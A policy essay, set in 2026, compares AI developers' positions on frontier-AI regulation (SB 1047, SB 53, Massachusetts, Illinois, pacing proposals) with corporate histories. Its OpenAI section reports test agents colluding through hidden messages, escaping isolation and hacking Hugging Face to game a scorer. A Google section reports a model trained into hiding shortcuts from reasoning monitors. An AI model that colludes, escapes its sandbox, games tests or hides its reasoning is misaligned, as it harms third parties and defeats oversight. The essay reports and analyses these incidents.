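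The explanation is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster AI research would speed up the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But the same information is commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell which concern determined a particular redaction. METR kept the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a less favorable conclusion than Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

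### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have regulated models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

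In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, if legislators amended it. The company objected to a proposed state agency and to letting the state penalize developers before any harm had occurred. It preferred to make companies liable for catastrophes that a better safety plan would have prevented. Legislators adopted many of its suggestions. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain.

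OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

Amodei has since described a larger role than the letters suggest, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He said he thought a veto was nearly certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, so he wrote several alternative structures for the bill and most of the letter proposing amendments, and he called the governor. The amendments weakened the bill but improved its chances, which is consistent with Anthropic wanting a law or wanting a milder one.

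### SB 53 and preemption

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require outside audits or set a maximum level of risk for a model.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. This counts as full backing for regulation because the bill was specific, binding on Anthropic and likely to pass. But supporting it required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's reply that the company had argued for a stronger version when supporting AI regulation was "politically perilous".

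Amodei has defended starting with transparency, arguing that disclosure would give legislators the evidence to write stricter rules later. The Transformer article *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that he also expected powerful AI within one or two years, which would leave little time for a second round of laws.

Anthropic has also opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. In June 2025, Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99–1 the next month. A year later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* conceded that transparency was "no longer sufficient" and said Congress should override state laws only by passing a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that those proposals included independent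 testing and government power to block dangerous deployments. Amodei says Anthropic pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in five other states, including Massachusetts, and played a key role in a still stronger law in Illinois.

### The two essays on pacing

In September 2026, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should deliberately slow gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that recursive self-improvement was already under way and had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions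 of dollars in damage.

Anthropic's own research directly supports the first reason. The second reason was another company's failure, though Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. The findings came shortly before the change of position, which is consistent with their having caused it. But the summer's incidents had also alarmed the public and legislators, so the timing doesn't show whether Anthropic acted from conviction or political pressure, just as it didn't for DuPont in 1986.

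Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying the 2023 models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could now make good use of a slowdown. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and a White House accord later encouraged similar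 steps across the industry.

The November essay proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test models, and the government could block releases, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
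- Embedded evaluators would check whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
- A speed limit would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

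Amodei also wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Other companies asked for the most protection on these same points. Philip Morris fought to keep federal limits on state tobacco laws, and the original carbon tax plan that ExxonMobil supported would have ended lawsuits over past emissions.

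### The voluntary steps

Anthropic is already doing some of this. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it during that time. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

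The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

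Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, which leaves the company free to abandon them. Anthropic has loosened a safety commitment before. Another of Calvin's nine criticisms was that a revision of its safety policy dropped promises to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends that change as necessary for flexibility.

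Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November at $83 a share, and the price had dipped below that the week before the essay. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, on the day Amodei published it. One morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, but shares do not usually rise when a company has just announced a serious loss of future income.

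### The leaked federal bill

Between the two essays, on October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison. The last column shows what Amodei proposed six weeks later.

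| Subject | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves, with no licensing or standards | Need a license and must meet standards | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Easier than under the draft | Government may block releases and internal training through a defined administrative process |
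| State laws | Overrides state laws on frontier AI and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides state laws on frontier AI | States may go further in most areas |

The draft set a high bar for blocking a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The incident that had alarmed Amodei in September hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so to block the model responsible, the government would have had to convince a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

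The judge would have decided without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The draft also required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", objected that it did not mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. He thought the bill would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they already were.

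Developers could have paid their evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and the states would have lost their power to add the missing rules themselves.

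Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He attributes its weaknesses to Anthropic's effort to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. Anthropic had some reason to fear this, because the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against political retaliation, but the draft gave it to every developer, including reckless ones.

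### Anthropic's explanations

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language in the company's draft bill was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He described the draft as a translation of the company's June proposals, which legislators had asked to see in bill form. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft left out some ideas, including pacing, that were too new to put into legal language.

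Amodei gave a fuller answer on December 7, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond what he intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). 凤凰网 adds that he took responsibility for two mistakes, packaging the text to look like a complete bill and writing the preemption clause too broadly. He said he had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that for a real bill he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

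This explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring. Legislators who ask a company for bill text may well copy it, and they could not have known that Anthropic's chief executive had not read the draft. The draft was also private, while the essays were public, and in the earlier cases private drafts and memos usually showed what a company wanted more accurately than its public statements did. But Amodei has now taken detailed public positions on preemption, liability and the power to block models, so the next text Anthropic circulates will be easy to check against them. He says he will lobby for AI legislation himself in the coming months.

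### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think Anthropic is asking for too much power over its own industry. Amodei's December post drew nearly 1.9 million views and many angry replies. One commenter asked why the head of a private company was designing American law and accused him of seeking control over who may develop AI. Others suspected that his real target was open-source models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's paid ones. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the June warning about recursive self-improvement came days after Anthropic reportedly filed to go public.

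The economics partly support this charge. Anthropic has already accepted some of the costs the law would impose. If embedded evaluators cost a developer $50 million a year, a law requiring them would add that much to each rival's costs without adding to Anthropic's. Amodei also argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which means the leading companies could expect to keep their lead. He supports tighter controls on chip exports to China as well, which would burden Chinese competitors, though there are also security reasons for the controls.

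Other features of the proposals do not fit the charge well. The rules would apply only at or near the frontier, whereas a company trying to keep out new competitors would want costly rules for everyone. The speed limit would most constrain the company with the best internal model for AI research, which Mowshowitz thought in August was probably Anthropic. Anthropic also does not ask for protection from lawsuits.

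In his September essay, Amodei wrote that advocating regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, and that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". In October, answering Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic's safety record, he listed decisions that he says cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay in releasing Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive but thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

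### The charge of asking too little

Many people who share Amodei's fears make the opposite complaint. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models will pass before humans lose control, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. Even then, the waits would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström also criticizes Anthropic for not adopting the 60–90 days that it wants the law to require.

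Two groups estimated the delays more carefully using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The first two columns of results are median estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and the last column is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
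|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay gains just two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate somewhat understates the gain. All these figures are very uncertain and assume that companies apply the waits consistently. Even the longer wait falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

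Anthropic responds that the 14 days are a "first small step" and that an agency could extend the wait substantially under the proposed law. The capability thresholds in the fifth principle could also cause much longer delays, depending on where the government set them. Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block models.

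The deeper disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose the benefits. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström would have Anthropic stop even if nobody else did. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

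## OpenAI, Google and other AI developers

The attack that alarmed Amodei in September 2026 began as a security test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In August OpenAI published a long account of its own failures, along with a report by outside researchers it had invited in. The same month, it lobbied against a Massachusetts proposal that would require regular outside evaluation. Google also opposed the proposal, and in October it published an embarrassing finding of its own.

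### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model working alone on a task. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and the internet, but it ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products.

The agents found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

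OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The company traced the attack to its agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

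The company could have known much earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the improvised message system and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the messages, so they fixed the immediate fault and let the tests resume.

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its role within about a day of discovering it. But it had less choice about disclosure than DuPont had with its water samples, because the victim had already made the attack public.

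### What the investigators found

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

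The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would reject such answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for them, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

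Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI traced some of this behavior to its own training. Attempts to probe the limits of the testing system became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then rewarded them. Unauthorized messages between agents also increased during training. The company thinks the messages began because it had taught models to work in teams on other tasks, and the models continued to do so on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

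Better safeguards would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the monitoring tests after it knew what to look for, so its results may somewhat overstate how well the monitors would handle a different kind of attack.

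METR's investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI set the investigation's questions and the dates it covered, which left out most of the earlier misconduct during training and the company's own response. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report to the company. METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its report noted otherwise.

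METR's researchers said they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Any evaluator that depends on a company's invitation will face the same pressure, which is the best argument for making such access a legal requirement.

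OpenAI's own report also had gaps. Forlini notes that it omitted the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents and seemed much less technical than the one Hugging Face had released a month earlier.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company said the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that it helped rally the industry behind an open letter about the danger.

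OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also isolating its tests more thoroughly and training models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible.

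A few weeks before Amodei published his first essay on pacing, OpenAI also promised to slow capability gains whenever its safeguards fell behind. The pause delayed products in a very competitive market, so it was more than a promise. But it was still voluntary, because OpenAI decided when to start it and would decide when to end it.

### The Massachusetts proposal

In July the Massachusetts Senate added rules on frontier AI to a large economic development bill. The version that came out of committee, *Senate No. 3178*, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main provisions would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, as California's SB 53 does, and to send the state attorney general regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

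The proposal concerns catastrophic risk, with nearly the same thresholds as Anthropic's leaked draft: at least 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the risk only has to be foreseeable and material, not imminent. The kinds of incident are also similar and include serious crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

*Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment by Senator Rush in the Massachusetts Senate, contains the outside checks that companies have been arguing about. It would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every 180 days and to hire an independent evaluator at least every 120 days to assess the danger from their models. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents. It would publish its own report, stating whether it disagreed with the company's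 conclusions and whether the company's redactions were appropriate. A separate annual audit would check the developer's compliance with most of the law's other requirements.

Developers could pay their evaluators, but could not make payment conditional on a favorable result. The leaked Anthropic draft had a similar rule, and critics warned that evaluators would compete to be lenient. The Massachusetts amendment partly addresses that objection by directing the attorney general to set standards for evaluators and look into licensing them, and by allowing public or pooled funding to supplement the companies' money.

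The fines are small. A developer could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on a brief study of one incident, so a thorough evaluation could easily cost more than the first fine. The committee's list of punishable violations doesn't mention failing to hire an evaluator. The list includes failing to publish required documents, which might cover the same conduct, but a court might have to decide.

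### Why OpenAI prefers the Illinois law

Illinois adopted a law in May that requires a yearly audit. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own safety framework. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if its framework was too weak for the models it was building.

| | Illinois law | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
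|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of compliance | Every year | Every year |
| Outside evaluation of the models' risks | Not part of the audit | At least every 120 days |
| Known supporters | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, AI safety groups |
| Known opponents | NetChoice and two other technology trade groups | OpenAI, Google |

OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill counts as backing regulation, as Anthropic's support for SB 53 did. Three trade groups were opposing the bill at the time, arguing that the audits it would require were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU center calls this argument weak, and it is partly circular, since few people will train as auditors for work that no law requires. New York had dropped a similar audit requirement from its RAISE Act after months of negotiations in which the industry was heavily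 involved.

Anthropic supports the language in the Massachusetts bill, and OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which cites The Information. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), summarizing the same reporting, says OpenAI wrote on August 18 and 19 to the legislators negotiating the bill and urged them to copy Illinois instead. METR's researchers had finished their last visit to OpenAI on August 16.

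OpenAI's position is easier to defend than those dates suggest. If Massachusetts copied Illinois, developers could prepare for one kind of audit rather than face different duties in each state. The shortage of evaluators is also a more serious problem for Massachusetts than for Illinois. If five companies met the thresholds there, they would need at least 15 evaluations a year as well as five audits. This work can be demanding. In METR's investigation, three researchers had more than 1,000 very long transcripts to review from about one week of activity, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

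The case for more frequent checks is that AI companies can get into trouble quickly. The first known message between OpenAI's agents appeared on May 12, and the main attack on Hugging Face was over by July 13, 62 days later. If outside checks happen at times unrelated to such episodes, the chance that one falls within a given episode is:

chance = length of the episode / time between checks

For a yearly check this is 62/365, or about 17%, and for a check every 120 days it is 62/120, or about 52%. An evaluator who was there at the right time might still miss the problem, because OpenAI's own employees saw some of the messages and didn't understand how serious they were. But an evaluator whose job was to look for dangerous behavior might have asked more questions about them.

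The proposal might not become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House passed its version of the bill 148–2 on July 8 without any rules on frontier AI, and that the Senate passed its own on July 24. Six legislators have been negotiating a common text since July 30. One of them is Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions.

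On December 3 the bill was still in negotiations. If the two chambers don't agree on it by January 5, 2027, it will expire and legislators will have to start again. The House majority leader, Michael Moran, said he did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then outstanding (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). The Senate's chief budget writer, one of the six negotiators, was more optimistic in December. The bill could also pass without the AI provisions, since the House never voted for them and the rest of the bill doesn't depend on them.

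### Google's training error

Google disclosed a training mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), about six weeks after reports that it opposed the Massachusetts rule. In one training run, it had meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but it accidentally applied the penalty to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well.

Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to omit from its reasoning the evidence that OpenAI's new monitors rely on. Google used the error to explain why it does not normally penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic had admitted a similar mistake in August.

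Publishing this was useful because other developers could make the same error and mistake the result for progress. It also did Google little harm, since Google chose which finding to release, when to release it and how to explain it, and could present the episode as a lesson it had already learned. Under the Massachusetts proposal, an outside evaluator would review the company's risk claims every four months and could publicly disagree with them. A company can therefore be sincere about sharing research and still oppose that rule, because it would lose control over what the public hears.

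Google may support some AI regulation even though it opposed one state's bill, but its October report is poor evidence that it does.

### Meta and xAI

Meta has been the most consistent opponent of rules on frontier AI among the large American developers. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general AI models. Signing the code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether they sign or not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

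Elon Musk's company xAI has a mixed record on regulation. Musk supported SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it. The following year, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the European code, and complained that other parts, including those on copyright, would harm innovation. These two decisions suggest that xAI accepts some rules on catastrophic risk and resists most others, but they are limited evidence.

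### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

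A limit like this needs a measure of ability that every company can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (average probability the model gave to each word that actually came next)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each correct next word, or in practice each word fragment. If that mean is one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing blindly among ten equally likely words. If the mean rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5. Lower scores mean better predictions, so an agreement would require stronger safeguards before any developer could go below a set perplexity. Developers can calculate the score with little computation during training, before anyone uses the model.

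Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to manipulate. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

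OpenAI's experience supports Kaplan's objection. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. OpenAI attributes much of what went wrong to habits that grew during reinforcement learning, and to agents that worked together with a very large amount of computing power for each task. A perplexity score would have revealed none of this. It might still be useful alongside other measures, as a warning that a new model is much more capable than the last.

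Altman and Brockman propose an agreement among companies rather than a law, so their plan would not count as support for regulation, even if its limits were stricter than any in the Illinois or Massachusetts texts. Companies can change an agreement faster than legislators can change a statute, which matters when nobody yet knows the right measure. But a company that expects to fall behind has a reason to leave or never join, and the others would then have to abandon their limits or risk falling behind themselves.

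The White House accord of September 29, 2026 encourages developers to give outside evaluators more access, but it is also voluntary and has the same weakness. A company that shut an evaluator out would risk embarrassment under the accord, whereas it could face a lawsuit from the attorney general under the Massachusetts proposal.

### Political spending

AI companies and their leaders are also trying to influence who writes the rules. The best-funded group at the start of the 2026 midterm campaign was Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers that included Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants a single national policy on AI instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex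 Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law while Brockman, its president, was helping to fund a group that campaigns against state AI laws. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, so the contribution isn't direct evidence of the company's position. The endorsement and the contribution are compatible if OpenAI regards state laws as a temporary substitute for a federal one, but legislators deciding how much weight to give the endorsement have good reason to ask about both.

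Anthropic has spent company money on the other side. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes federal preemption of state laws unless there is a strong national standard. Meta also used company money to set up super PACs in 2025, including one that supports state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

Leading the Future's initial commitments were about five times as large as Anthropic's donation. Both figures predate most of the midterm campaign, so they don't measure what either side eventually spent. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the donation, since the rules Public First Action supports would bind its competitors too. But the donation went to a group working for laws that some states were already passing, whereas ExxonMobil gave $1 million to support a carbon tax that its own lobbyist expected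 to fail.

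## What separates companies that backed regulation from those that resisted

No single condition explains why companies backed regulation in some cases and resisted it in others. DuPont and Philip Morris each eventually backed a specific, binding rule on a product they had defended for years. But DuPont (on PFOA), Exxon (on climate change) and Meta (on teenagers' use of social media) responded to their own research with secrecy, public expressions of doubt, or opposition to the rules that would have affected them most.

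| | DuPont, CFCs (1986–88) | DuPont, PFOA (from 1984) | Exxon, climate (1990s) | Philip Morris, cigarettes (2000–09) | Meta, teenagers (since 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the finding | Mostly public | DuPont and 3M | Mostly public | Mostly public | Meta, though outsiders had published similar work |
| Substitute | Expected in about five years | None ready | Natural gas, in part | None | None as profitable |
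| Position against competitors | Strong, if the rule was worldwide | No clear advantage | Mixed: gas would gain on coal | Market leader | No clear advantage under design rules; Apple and Google would pay for app store rules |
| Liability exposure | Very low | High if the neighbors found out | Low at the time | Very high, with documents already public | Low at first, high since 2022 |
| Threat of a harsher rule | High | Very low | Low in the United States | Moderate | Moderate and rising |
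| Share of revenue | 2% | About 3% | Nearly all | More than half | Nearly all, counting users of every age |
| Response | Backed a cap, then a phase-out | Concealed the findings | Doubt campaign | Backed FDA regulation after decades of doubt campaigning | Kept much of its research private and resisted design rules |

The share of DuPont's revenue that depended on PFOA is a rough estimate. The company's $16.5 million settlement with the EPA was less than 2% of a year's revenue from products that depended on PFOA, so those products brought in more than $825 million a year. DuPont's total revenue was then about $27 billion a year.

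### Which conditions matter

The threat of a harsher rule best fits the record of which companies backed regulation and which resisted. DuPont in 1986 and Philip Morris in 2000 backed regulation when they expected it whatever they did. DuPont resisted on PFOA when it faced almost no prospect of a rule, and Exxon resisted the Kyoto Protocol when it could count on the Senate to reject it. Meta is a partial exception, because it kept resisting design rules after the Senate passed one 91–3. But its campaign for age checks in app stores looks like an attempt to get a milder rule adopted first.

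A company that benefits from a rule may support it even if it doesn't fear a worse one. Chemours, for example, asked the EPA for tighter limits on HFCs because it already sold the replacements.

The availability of substitutes explains DuPont's support for regulating CFCs well, but it doesn't explain why Philip Morris supported tobacco regulation. Philip Morris had no substitute for cigarettes and didn't need one, because the law it supported left them on the market. A substitute matters most when a rule would remove the product. Even then it may not be enough to win a company's support, since DuPont already had a list of possible CFC substitutes when it fought the EPA's proposed ban in 1980.

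An advantage over competitors also helps explain why DuPont and Philip Morris backed regulation, but Exxon is an exception. It campaigned against limits on carbon emissions even though, like BP and Shell, it produced a great deal of natural gas, which would have become more competitive with coal under those limits.

Liability can push a company to support regulation or resist it. Before outsiders have the evidence, a company may hide it for fear of lawsuits, as DuPont did with PFOA. By 2000, lawsuits had already forced Philip Morris's documents into the open, so changing its position was less risky. The company also hoped jurors would see it as reformed.

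A product's share of revenue is a poor guide to whether a company will support regulating it. DuPont concealed the danger of a chemical used to make products that brought in about 3% of its sales, while Philip Morris asked for regulation of a product that brought in more than half of its revenue. The share matters more for how strict a rule the company can accept. Exxon could not have agreed to phase out oil the way DuPont agreed to phase out CFCs.

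Whether people outside the company have the evidence may matter as much as any of these factors. People don't propose rules against dangers they don't know about, so a company that keeps its findings secret also removes the threat of regulation that might have led it to support a rule. DuPont and Philip Morris backed rules on dangers that outside scientists had documented. But public evidence isn't sufficient either, because Exxon resisted regulation despite plenty of it.

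### A simple decision rule

Most of these conditions fit into one comparison. Let N be the company's profit with no rule, R its profit under the proposed rule and H its profit under a harsher one, each after subtracting the expected cost of lawsuits. Let q be the chance that resisting brings the harsher rule. Backing the proposed rule pays when:

R > (1 − q)N + qH

The right-hand side is what the company can expect if it resists. Solving for q gives the threat needed to make backing worthwhile:

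q > (N − R) / (N − H)

| Situation | N | R | H | Backing pays when |
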